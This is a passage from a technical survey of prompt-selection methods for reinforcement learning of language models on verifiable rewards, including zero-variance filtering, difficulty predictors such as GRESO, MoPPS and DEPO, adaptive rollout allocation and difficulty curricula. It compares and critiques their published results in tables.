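|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but 0 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 59 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | about 2,000 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

Either band effectively excludes a prompt with a 10% pass rate from training until the policy improves on it by learning from other prompts. The narrowest band rejects almost half the groups even when the pass rate is exactly 50%.

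The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had already had supervised training on about 1,100 worked solutions, using 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Bae and colleagues averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks, including the 30-problem AIME. The last column excludes the AIME.

| Accepted share of correct answers | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
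| No filter | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Anything but 0 and 1 | 28.1% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 35.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | 35.7% |

(The paper prints 27.3% for the second row, but the five scores it lists average 28.1%.)

Averaged over all five benchmarks, accuracy seems to rise steadily as the band narrows to between 0.3 and 0.7. But a single AIME problem moves that average by 0.7 points, and without the AIME, the 0.1 to 0.9 band does no better than plain GRPO. About half the total gain came from rejecting only all-correct and all-wrong groups.

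Results from one-sided filters also suggest a good deal of noise. Rejecting only all-wrong groups gave 24.9% and rejecting only all-correct groups gave 24.2%, both below plain GRPO, although rejecting both kinds together helped. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the need to balance reinforcing good answers with penalizing bad ones. But if these groups had zero advantage, replacing either kind should have helped or done nothing.

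Besides correctness, the rewards in this experiment included up to one point for the required format and up to one for staying in English. The filter used only the correctness score. In the plain run, a group of 16 wrong answers could therefore still produce an update based on formatting or language, which GRPO would have scaled up to full size when it divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The filter removed such groups, so some of its benefit may also have come from preventing these updates.

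With Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO reached 39.6%. Rejecting only all-correct and all-wrong groups gave 39.9%, and the 0.3 to 0.7 band gave 41.8%, so the narrower band accounted for 1.9 of the 2.2 points gained.

Runs filtered to the 0.4 to 0.6 band passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the steps. Filtered runs also passed it in less wall-clock time. However, the narrowest band needed so many more rollouts to fill a batch that its total training time could be longer than that of wider bands.

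The theory behind the method is the variance-based lower bound from the previous section, which fails for right-or-wrong rewards when the KL penalty is weak. Bae and colleagues also consider graded rewards. For any reward $r$ with mean $\mu$, the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\right].$$

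If the rewards follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ exactly, for any penalty strength. The case for selecting by variance is therefore stronger for normally distributed rewards than for the binary ones in the experiments. In both cases, though, the divergence measures only how far the best policy is from the current one, and training may approach a prompt's distant optimum very slowly.

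Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, trained Qwen3-4B with eight rollouts per prompt and kept only groups with at least one correct answer but no more than half correct. They tested this filter with DAPO and with their own method, ReNCE, which raises the probability of each of the best answers in a group relative to the worse ones. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Only zero-variance groups rejected | Groups over half correct also rejected |
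|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |

The stricter cutoff made no clear difference to DAPO, while ReNCE without it improved at first and then diverged. Zhang and Stratos suggest that easy prompts give ReNCE too weak a contrast between good and bad answers. The size of the updates doesn't obviously support this. For a group with $n$ wrong answers, and without ReNCE's optional margin term, the first update after sampling is proportional to

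$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average score vectors of the correct and wrong answers. A group with one wrong answer in eight therefore has 63% of the factor of an evenly split group, close to the 66% under GRPO. The instability more likely arises in later updates, since the optimizer made 16 per batch of rollouts.

ReNCE's lead over DAPO in the table is also hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't control for the total number of rollouts. ReNCE trained for 50 rounds of generation and DAPO for 80, with different amounts of filtering.

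### Dropping and removing at a larger scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared methods by computing time, which avoids the problem with counting steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its pass rate on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

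Here $C$ is the computing time, $R_0$ the initial pass rate and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $b$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The fit can distinguish a method that learns faster from one that reaches a higher final pass rate.

Dropping zero-variance groups without replacing them gave a higher ceiling than keeping them in the loss. This is surprising because these runs had no KL penalty, so dropping the groups could only change the size of the updates. The effect was much weaker in a second test, in which Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Three repeats of the full recipe gave an error margin of ±0.02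 on the ceiling, so small differences between single runs mean little.

ScaleRL also permanently removes prompts once their recorded pass rate reaches 90%, on the assumption that easy prompts stay easy. This assumption agrees with the measurements described earlier. Removing these prompts, too, raised the fitted ceiling in the first set of experiments.

The risk of removing a prompt by mistake depends on how many answers the decision is based on. In a group of 16, at least 90% correct means 15 or 16 correct answers. If the decision is based on one such group, a prompt with a true pass rate of 60% has a 0.3% chance of removal per visit. Zhang and Stratos remove prompts when more than 80% of eight answers are correct, which means seven or eight. Under that rule, the same prompt has an 11% chance of removal per visit, or 43% over five visits, although nearly all of its groups would be informative.

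Some teams remove easy prompts before training starts. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* sampled eight answers per prompt from the initial policy and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. Under this rule, a prompt with a true pass rate of 50% has a 14% chance of being removed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* reused these filtered prompts to save time and relied on replacing zero-variance groups during training.

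Removing solved prompts shifts training toward the hard ones, and the model may forget what it could do before. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 problems, each of which it had failed 128 times in a row. Its performance on easier problems collapsed. When half of the training set consisted of problems with initial pass rates of 30% to 60%, most of the forgetting disappeared, but results on the hard problems were slightly worse. Adding problems with initial pass rates of 60% to 90% did not help and sometimes made results worse on both easy and hard problems.

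These experiments fixed the training set in advance, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts that a policy learns to solve during training. ScaleRL's held-out problems, which included easy ones, came from the same collection as its training problems. Removing easy prompts still improved its results, so forgetting was evidently not severe enough to cancel the benefit. A cautious practitioner could still return removed prompts to the pool if the policy starts failing them. The next section describes methods that skip easy prompts with some probability instead of removing them.

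### Fast answers in asynchronous systems

In an asynchronous system, the policy keeps generating while the optimizer trains on finished rollouts, which makes it easier to replace discarded prompts. *Olmo 3* uses a method it calls *active sampling*, in which the trainer collects groups as they finish, discards those with zero variance, and queues new prompts until the batch is full. Unlike a fixed threefold multiplier, this method doesn't require estimating in advance how many extra prompts to generate. *Olmo 3* reports that active sampling made training considerably more stable and stopped the effective batch from shrinking.

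A trainer that takes whichever groups finish first gets too many short answers, because hard problems often need long answers and their groups finish late. If the system eventually uses every group, the shortage of long answers is mostly limited to the start of training. The shortage persists if the system cancels unfinished groups, as the filter of Bae and colleagues does by stopping all remaining generation once a batch is full.

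Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, describe a remedy. Before the first update, their system generates several times as many rollouts as a batch needs, so that long ones have time to finish. At each step it sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into as many bins as the buffer and batch sizes allow, and draws from every bin. It takes the oldest rollouts in each bin first, before they become too outdated to use. The report does not measure how much this improves the final model.

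Replacing discarded groups also has a less visible drawback when the verifier is unreliable. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, as in an earlier section, and the policy has mastered 90% of its prompts and solves the rest half the time. With groups of eight, about three quarters of the groups that look informative are then mastered prompts with a grading error. Without filtering, these groups make up a smaller part of the batch, most of which gives no signal. Dynamic sampling fills the whole batch with informative-looking groups in the same proportions, so it generates more answers but trains largely on grading errors. Removing mastered prompts would help, as long as the errors don't push their recorded pass rates below the cutoff.

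For agents, crashes also cause false failures. The Solar Open 2 system records the reason for each failure and excludes rollouts that failed because of the software environment. If more than half of the group remains, it copies valid rollouts to restore the group's size. Otherwise, it discards the group.

### Filtering with KL and entropy terms

Whether to drop zero-variance groups matters more when the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because these terms still apply to those groups. Such groups are common on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 3%, 61% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and an entropy bonus pushes the policy toward more varied text on all of them, with no difference in reward to indicate which variations are useful.

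Cheng and colleagues tested combinations of these terms and the filter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. On the easy problems described earlier, training with both terms gave the highest reward. Without a large enough entropy bonus, the policy's answers quickly became too similar and learning stalled.

On the hard problems, the KL and entropy terms made training unstable, and the answers became longer and more random. Dropping zero-variance groups from these terms as well as from the reward part reduced the instability, but it returned when the policy found rare successes. Leaving out the KL and entropy terms made training steadier and raised the reward. Cheng and colleagues therefore used no zero-variance filter in their main experiments on either set of problems.

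This is evidence against relying on the filter to make an entropy bonus safe on hard prompts. The experiment did not test replacing groups, so it isn't evidence against doing that. DAPO, ScaleRL and Olmo 3 train without a KL penalty, so their filters have no KL term to unbalance.

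## Predicting which prompts will be informative before sampling

Dynamic sampling discards zero-variance groups only after the policy has generated them. A trainer could avoid much of this wasted generation by predicting which prompts will give informative groups and sampling only those. The prediction can't be perfect, because the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, even if a prompt's pass rate is known to be exactly 10%, a group of eight has only a 57% chance of being informative.

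Many papers compare their predictor with dynamic sampling. A predictor that matches dynamic sampling's performance with half the rollouts does save compute, but comparing it with plain GRPO at an equal budget is a stricter test.

### Skipping prompts by their reward history

The simplest predictor assumes that a prompt's next group will resemble its recent ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, use this idea in a method called GRESO. If a prompt's last $z$ groups all had zero variance, GRESO skips it with probability

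$$1 - p_e^{\,z},$$

where $p_e$ is a base probability of trying the prompt again. With $p_e = 0.5$, GRESO skips a prompt half the time after one zero-variance group and 87.5% of the time after three. An informative group resets $z$ to 0.

GRESO keeps separate values of $p_e$ for all-correct and all-wrong prompts and adjusts them by one percentage point per step, aiming for 8.3% all-correct groups and 16.7% all-wrong groups. The all-wrong target is higher because hard prompts may become solvable as the policy improves.

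In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 80% of the prompts that had ever produced a zero-variance group did so again. By itself, this is weak evidence that past results predict which prompts will be informative, since about 80% of all groups had zero variance late in training. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are stronger evidence. Late in training, the share of informative groups stayed above 70% with GRESO and fell to about 20% with dynamic sampling.

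The table shows results after training on a mixture of the DAPO and MATH datasets. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the hours cover 1,000 steps.

| Model | Accuracy, dynamic sampling | Accuracy, GRESO | Hours, dynamic sampling | Hours, GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.0% | 60.5% | 101.9 | 72.7 |
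| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% | 57.5% | 178.0 | 88.3 |

For the largest model, GRESO reduced the number of rollouts from 13.1 million to 6.3 million. The baseline used more compute, and the table has no plain GRPO run with GRESO's budget. Part of the saving comes from how GRESO fills batches rather than from prediction. When a batch is nearly full, GRESO generates only about as many further groups as it needs, while the baseline always generates a full round. The accuracies come from the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, so they are biased upward for both methods.

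### Estimating each pass rate with Bayesian updates

GRESO records only whether a group was informative, so it treats a group with one correct answer out of eight the same as a group with four. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* introduces MoPPS, which estimates each prompt's pass rate. For each prompt, it keeps a beta distribution over the pass rate, $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of correct and wrong answers. Every prompt starts at $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all pass rates as equally likely. After a group with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the plain Bayesian update adds $k$ to $\alpha$ and $G-k$ to $\beta$.

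Old counts describe an older policy, so MoPPS shrinks them toward their starting values $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ before adding new ones:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + k, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + G - k.$$

Suppose the policy solves a prompt once in eight attempts early in training and eight times in eight much later.

| Results so far | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
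|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1), mean 50% | Beta(1, 1), mean 50% |
| 1 of 8 | Beta(2, 8), mean 20% | Beta(2, 8), mean 20% |
| 1 of 8, then 8 of 8 | Beta(10, 8), mean 56% | Beta(9.5, 4.5), mean 68% |

If the pass rate is now 95%, two thirds of further groups will be all correct. But the undiscounted estimate of 56% makes the prompt look almost ideal, because seven failures by a weaker policy still count in full. Discounting corrects this faster. After another perfect group, the undiscounted estimate is 69% and the discounted estimate is 83%. Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, since with $\lambda = 0.5$ it never rests on the equivalent of more than 16 answers.

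To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random value from each candidate's beta distribution and takes the prompts whose values are closest to 50%. This is *Thompson sampling*, and it allows prompts with uncertain success rates to be selected. A new prompt's value falls between 40% and 60% one time in five. After one group of eight failures, the prompt's distribution is Beta(1, 9) and that probability falls to 1%.

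This creates a second kind of stale estimate. The policy may learn to solve the failed prompt by training on others, but the prompt's estimate can't change until MoPPS samples it again. The published algorithm's discounting doesn't help because it applies only to prompts in the current batch. Discounting every prompt's counts at each step would let MoPPS select neglected prompts again.

The paper also proves a bound on the estimation error, but applying it repeatedly gives a limit above 50 percentage points, which is no better than the maximum error from always guessing a pass rate of 50%. The empirical evidence is better, with a rank correlation above 0.5 between predicted and measured pass rates. But that correlation covers only the prompts MoPPS selected, so it doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate for the prompts it neglected.

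Unlike GRESO, MoPPS includes a uniform sampling baseline with the same number of rollouts. The models were trained on MATH, and accuracy is averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Selection method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Rollouts | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.6% | 737,000 | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
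| MoPPS | 51.8% | 737,000 | 62.2% | 287,000 |

MoPPS scored about three points higher than uniform selection with the same number of rollouts and nearly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of its rollouts. But performance collapsed in the uniform runs on MATH, so some of the gain may come from more stable training. On Countdown, MoPPS performed comparably to dynamic sampling with 21% of its rollouts.

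### Predicting difficulty from the text of the prompt

A prompt the policy has never tried has no past results to base a prediction on. This *cold-start* problem is serious for large datasets, where a run may end before most prompts come up twice. A model that takes the prompt's text as input can make predictions for untried prompts using what it learned from others.

In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train BERT, a small text encoder, alongside the policy. BERT learns to predict the share of correct answers in a group and the policy's perplexity on the question, which measures how improbable the text is under the policy. A third training term penalizes BERT for ranking a harder prompt as easier, which keeps it from predicting the average for every prompt.

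The estimator's first predictions are almost random, so DEPO trains it for 100 steps without filtering any prompts. After that, the policy generates answers only for prompts with a predicted pass rate between 20% and 80%.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 1,000 steps on DAPO's mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU-hours |
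|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO scores 1.5 points higher than GRPO at equal compute. Replacing dynamic sampling with the estimator cut DAPO's GPU-hours by 41% without hurting accuracy. But the table doesn't show how much DAPO gained from filtering, because it has no DAPO run without filtering.

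With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DEPO beat GRPO by 0.3 points on the same data, 0.8 on an easier dataset and 1.5 on a harder one. Fewer of DAPO's problems were too easy or too hard for this model, so a filter had less to remove. Without the perplexity task, the smaller model reached 38.0%, about the same as plain GRPO.

### Checking candidates against the current policy

*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses stale estimates with a method called HIVE. HIVE first selects candidate prompts using a GRESO-style reward history and the *entropy* of each prompt's past answers, which measures how uncertain the policy was about each next token. It then runs the current policy on each candidate prompt without generating an answer, computes the policy's average uncertainty about the prompt's tokens, and keeps the candidates whose average is at or above the median.

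The check adds 0.82 seconds per step, less than 0.4% of the step time, because reading a prompt takes far less compute than answering it several times. However, the check is only indirectly connected to reward spread, since a question's wording may be hard for the policy to predict even when the policy solves it every time. HIVE's supporting theorem assumes that uncertainty about the prompt rises with uncertainty about the answer, and this assumption most needs evidence. The median rule also rejects about half of the candidates even when all of them would be informative.

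Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 3.9 million rollouts and 86 hours in total with HIVE, 6.3 million rollouts and 112 hours with GRESO, and 13.1 million rollouts and 198 hours with dynamic sampling. No plain GRPO run had an equal budget.

HIVE's accuracy advantage is doubtful. It averaged 59.7% over six benchmarks, against 57.8% for dynamic sampling, but almost all of the difference comes from MATH500. Without that benchmark, the averages are 53.1% and 52.8%. The HIVE paper also lists GRESO's MATH500 accuracy as 93.2%, while Zheng and colleagues reported 82.2% for the same model and training data. The dynamic sampling accuracies for both Qwen2.5-Math models all match those of Zheng and colleagues, which suggests that the HIVE team reused them. The paper is therefore not an independent replication of GRESO's comparison, although the HIVE team has released its code.

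### Trying a few rollouts first

A trainer can also measure a prompt's difficulty by sampling a few answers. *SPEED-RL* generates four to eight trial answers per prompt and drops the prompt if they are all correct or all wrong. Otherwise it generates the rest of the group and trains on all the answers. This method needs no history, and the trial answers come from the current policy. To save time, it generates the remaining answers for one batch in the same call as the trial answers for the next.

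The example on the project page samples four trial answers per prompt, then 20 more for each prompt that passes. The table compares this with dynamic sampling in groups of 24.

| Pass rate | Passes a trial of 4 | Full group of 24 is informative | Rollouts per accepted prompt, with trial | Rollouts per accepted prompt, dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 21% | 122 | 112 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 71% | 42 | 34 |
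| 0.5 | 88% | almost 100% | 25 | 24 |

The trial saves rollouts on prompts the policy never or always solves, because rejecting one takes four rollouts instead of 24, but it doesn't save any at these pass rates. If half of the prompts are impossible and the rest have a pass rate of 50%, the average number of rollouts per accepted prompt falls from 48 to 29. Impossible prompts may be common, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed all 50 attempts on 25.8% of 1,000 DAPO problems. But the trial also rejects 81% of prompts with a pass rate of 5%, most of which would have been informative with a full group of rollouts.

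The experiments measured the time to reach a target accuracy on the same hardware. When training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems, RLOO took 13.5 hours to reach 45% on held-out problems without the trial and 3.6 hours with it. DAPO took 12.1 hours without the trial and 5.0 with it. On a larger dataset, the trial reduced DAPO's time on the same test much less, from 17.1 hours to 15.1.

A notice on the paper's first page, dated September 5, 2025, says that an issue is under investigation and that the results and conclusions may change. The *SPEED-RL* project page reports speedups of two to six times but does not include this notice. The code is public, so others can check the results.

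### Giving prompts unequal numbers of rollouts

Instead of choosing between a full group and none, a trainer can vary the group size. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this with a method called VIP. It predicts pass rates from past results on prompts with similar text, which eases the cold start, and then divides a fixed budget to minimize the variance of the gradient estimate. For RLOO, the problem is

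$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_B}\; \sum_{q=1}^{B} \frac{p_q(1-p_q)}{n_q - 1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{q=1}^{B} n_q = C, \qquad L \le n_q \le U,$$

where $n_q$ is the number of rollouts for prompt $q$, $p_q$ its predicted pass rate, $C$ the total budget, and $L$ and $U$ limits on the group size. This version leaves out a constant that VIP assumes to be equal for all prompts. Away from the limits, the last rollout must reduce the variance equally for every prompt, which makes $n_q - 1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_q(1-p_q)}$.

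If two prompts have pass rates p of 50% and 10% and the budget is 18 rollouts, VIP reserves one rollout per prompt and splits the other 16 in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second. The first prompt gets n = 11 rollouts and the second gets n = 7. Compared with nine rollouts each, this lowers the sum of p(1 − p)/(n − 1) by 6%, from 0.0425 to 0.040. But it also lowers the chance that the harder prompt's group is informative, from 61% to 52%.

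The example shows a weakness in the criterion. Very hard prompts have low variance because their gradient estimate is nearly always zero, not because it is informative. The derivation also replaces each rollout's score vector with its norm and assumes that this norm is uncorrelated with the reward. Under these assumptions the expected update is zero, so the theory describes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

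VIP nevertheless did well with equal rollout budgets. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on DAPO's problems with two algorithms and two budgets, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. VIP raised average accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. With an average of eight rollouts per prompt, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under Dr. GRPO from 19.0% to 23.7% on the 2024 AIME and left it at 10.0% on the 2025 AIME. Individual differences mean little on such small tests. Prediction and allocation took about 1% of training time, and the code is public.

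*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates the most rollouts for prompts where one outcome is rare. It samples in rounds and stops sampling a prompt once it has a set number of correct answers. The *balanced* version also requires a set number of wrong ones. Hard prompts get more rollouts because correct answers to them are rare. The main experiments limited each prompt to 32 rollouts. At a pass rate of 5%, 32 rollouts include at least one correct answer 81% of the time, compared with 19% for the four rollouts in SPEED-RL's trial.

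The optimizer then trains on just four of the answers, two correct and two wrong if possible, but uses all of them to compute the baseline. Xiong and colleagues aim to maximize $\log p$, so they divide the update by the measured pass rate. However, choosing equal numbers of correct and wrong answers already changes the weights. When both kinds are available, the expected update is

$$\frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2p}\,(m_+ - m_-),$$

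where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average score vectors of correct and wrong answers. The factor for $\log p$ would be $1-p$. The two agree at a pass rate of 50%, but at both 5% and 95% the actual update is about 9.5 times as large as intended. The method therefore gives extra weight to nearly mastered prompts as well as hard ones.

The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 600 steps.

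| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts per prompt | 45.3% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt | 46.1% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt | 47.3% |
| DAPO | 45.9% |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | 47.6% |

The balanced version generated about eight to ten rollouts per prompt, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO with eight rollouts, which it beat by 1.5 points. It took 2.8 times as long per step as GRPO with four rollouts. On three other models it gained 1.1 to 1.3 points, but only over GRPO with four rollouts, which had a smaller budget. The code is public.

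### Correcting for the prompts left out

Selecting prompts before sampling changes the training objective, as any uneven sampling does. *SPEED-RL* proves that, with RLOO, its trial step maximizes the average of an increasing function of the pass rate, so a policy that solves every prompt is still optimal.

Importance weights can correct the bias from selecting prompts when the trainer knows each prompt's chance of selection. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use them in DPPO, a method introduced in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*. DPPO ranks prompts by their average absolute advantage in the previous pass through the data. It skips each prompt in the lower half with a fixed probability $r$, and a skipped prompt keeps its old score. The lower-half prompts that it doesn't skip get a weight proportional to $1/(1-r)$.

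Suppose there are 100 prompts and $r = 0.5$. On average, 25 of the 50 low-scoring prompts remain, along with all 50 others. DPPO gives the low-scoring prompts a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.75, so each half has a total weight of 37.5, and the expected update is the same as without skipping. The unequal weights add noise, so by Kish's formula the 75 remaining groups are equivalent to about 67 equally weighted ones.

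Weighting prompts by the inverse of their selection probability corrects for selection only if every prompt has some chance of being selected. DEPO never samples prompts outside its 20% to 80% band, so no weight can restore them. GRESO's rule allows the correction, but a prompt skipped 87.5% of the time would need a weight of 8 whenever it appeared, and one noisy group could then dominate a batch.

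DPPO also drops some answers with small advantages after generation and reweights the rest, which saves only the compute needed to train on the dropped answers. For Qwen3-4B trained on MATH, DPPO was 2.37 times as fast as full-batch GRPO and scored 3.36 points higher on average over six benchmarks, even though GRPO used more compute. Some of the speedup may come from packing answers more densely into memory, which is unrelated to selection. The theory also doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, since a correction that reproduces GRPO's expected update with fewer answers should at best match GRPO.

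### Reusing good prompts with fresh answers

A prompt whose latest group of answers was evenly split between correct and incorrect will probably be informative again if it is reused soon. *Prompt replay* stores prompts with a measured pass rate between 25% and 75% and reuses those closest to 50% first. It doesn't store answers; the current policy generates new ones each time, so the rollouts need no importance weights. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) instead reuses whole groups of old answers and must keep track of the policy that generated them.

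In the main experiments, a prompt had to wait 10 steps before reuse and could return at most 15 times. Reused prompts could fill three quarters of each batch of 32 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics and used Olmo 3's training code as the baseline. Replay reduced the number of zero-variance groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but the baseline caught up. The team blames overly aggressive settings. At the maximum rate of reuse, only eight prompts per step are new, so one pass through the smaller dataset's 13,000 prompts takes about 1,600 steps instead of 400.

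*Prompt replay* tuned the waiting time on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the results did not carry over to other model families. Because Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with spurious rewards, the paper warns against testing GRPO methods on it alone. All of SPEED-RL's experiments and much of the evidence for GRESO, HIVE, VIP and Reinforce-Ada come from the Qwen2.5-Math family.

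## Difficulty curricula

A *difficulty curriculum* is a rule that changes the difficulty of the training prompts as the policy improves. It can follow a preset schedule or depend on the policy's results. A fixed filter, such as removing every prompt that the initial policy solves more than 62.5% of the time, is not a curriculum because it selects prompts only once. Some of the predictors in the previous section fall between a fixed filter and a curriculum. MoPPS, for example, always targets pass rates near 50%, but it selects harder prompts as the policy learns.

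Easy prompts produce informative groups from the start, and what the policy learns from them may raise its pass rate on hard prompts above zero. This is a reason to include easy prompts in the training data. Justifying a curriculum also requires showing that the order of the prompts matters, and many experiments don't separate the effect of order from the effect of including easy prompts.

### Three measures of difficulty

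People can label a prompt's difficulty, a reference model can attempt it many times, or the trainer can use the current policy's own pass rate. The three may disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Human label (1 to 5) | Reference model's pass rate | Current policy's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40% | 70% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 10% |
| C | 5 | 70% | 95% |

The order of the problems from easiest to hardest is A, B, C for humans; B, C, A for the reference model; and C, A, B for the policy. Only the policy's pass rate determines how often a group is informative.

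*Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared human difficulty labels on MATH problems with the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average success rate fell from 86.0% at level 1 to 52.7% at level 5. For individual problems, however, the correlation was only −0.34, so the label accounts for about 12% of the variation in success rate. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings correlated about as strongly (−0.32) on a larger collection of problems.

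### Fixed schedules

The simplest curriculum trains on one level at a time, from easy to hard. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, proposed smoother schedules under the name E2H. They divide the prompts into $K = 4$ levels, numbered here from $k = 0$ (trivial) to $k = 3$ (hard). At step $t$ of $T$, the cosine schedule samples each level in proportion to

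$$\alpha_t\,(K-1-k) + (1-\alpha_t)\,k, \qquad \alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The Gaussian schedule moves a bell curve across the levels and samples in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t - k)^2}{2w^2}\right), \qquad x_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{b}(K-1).$$

The width $w$ controls how many levels the policy trains on at once, and a smaller $b$ moves training away from trivial prompts sooner. The table shows the resulting share of each level, with $b = 0.25$ and $w = 0.75$ for the Gaussian schedule.

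| Schedule | Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Start | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Cosine | After a quarter of the steps | 43% | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine | End | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Gaussian | Start | 69% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Gaussian | After a quarter of the steps | 1% | 18% | 54% | 27% |
| Gaussian | End | 0% | 2% | 29% | 69% |

Parashar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, MATH and Blocksworld, a task of planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. These are the accuracies on hard problems:

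| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels mixed equally | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian, $b = 0.25$, $w = 0.75$ | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian, $b = 0.5$, $w = 0.5$ | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, $b = 0.75$, $w = 0.25$ | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The paper's main results use the best Gaussian setting for each task, which gives that schedule three chances to beat the equal mix. No single setting won clearly on all three tasks, and the two that did badly on Blocksworld did far worse than the equal mix.

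Some of these differences may come from unstable training. The paper gives two scores for the equal mix on hard Blocksworld problems, 26.3% and 21.1%. On medium Blocksworld problems, the cosine schedule reached 15.5% with GRPO and 96.4% with DAPO, so its low score with GRPO may be weak evidence against the schedule.

### How a fixed order goes stale

A fixed schedule depends on a forecast of how fast the policy will learn. Suppose the policy initially solves four prompts 50%, 25%, 10% and 3.6% of the time, or at odds of 1, 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27. The trainer expects each round of training to triple the odds of success on every prompt, and so plans to train on one prompt per round, each when its pass rate is 50%. In fact, each round multiplies the odds by nine.

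| Round | Scheduled prompt | Planned pass rate | Actual pass rate | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | B | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | C | 50% | 90% | 57% |
| 4 | D | 50% | 96% | 25% |

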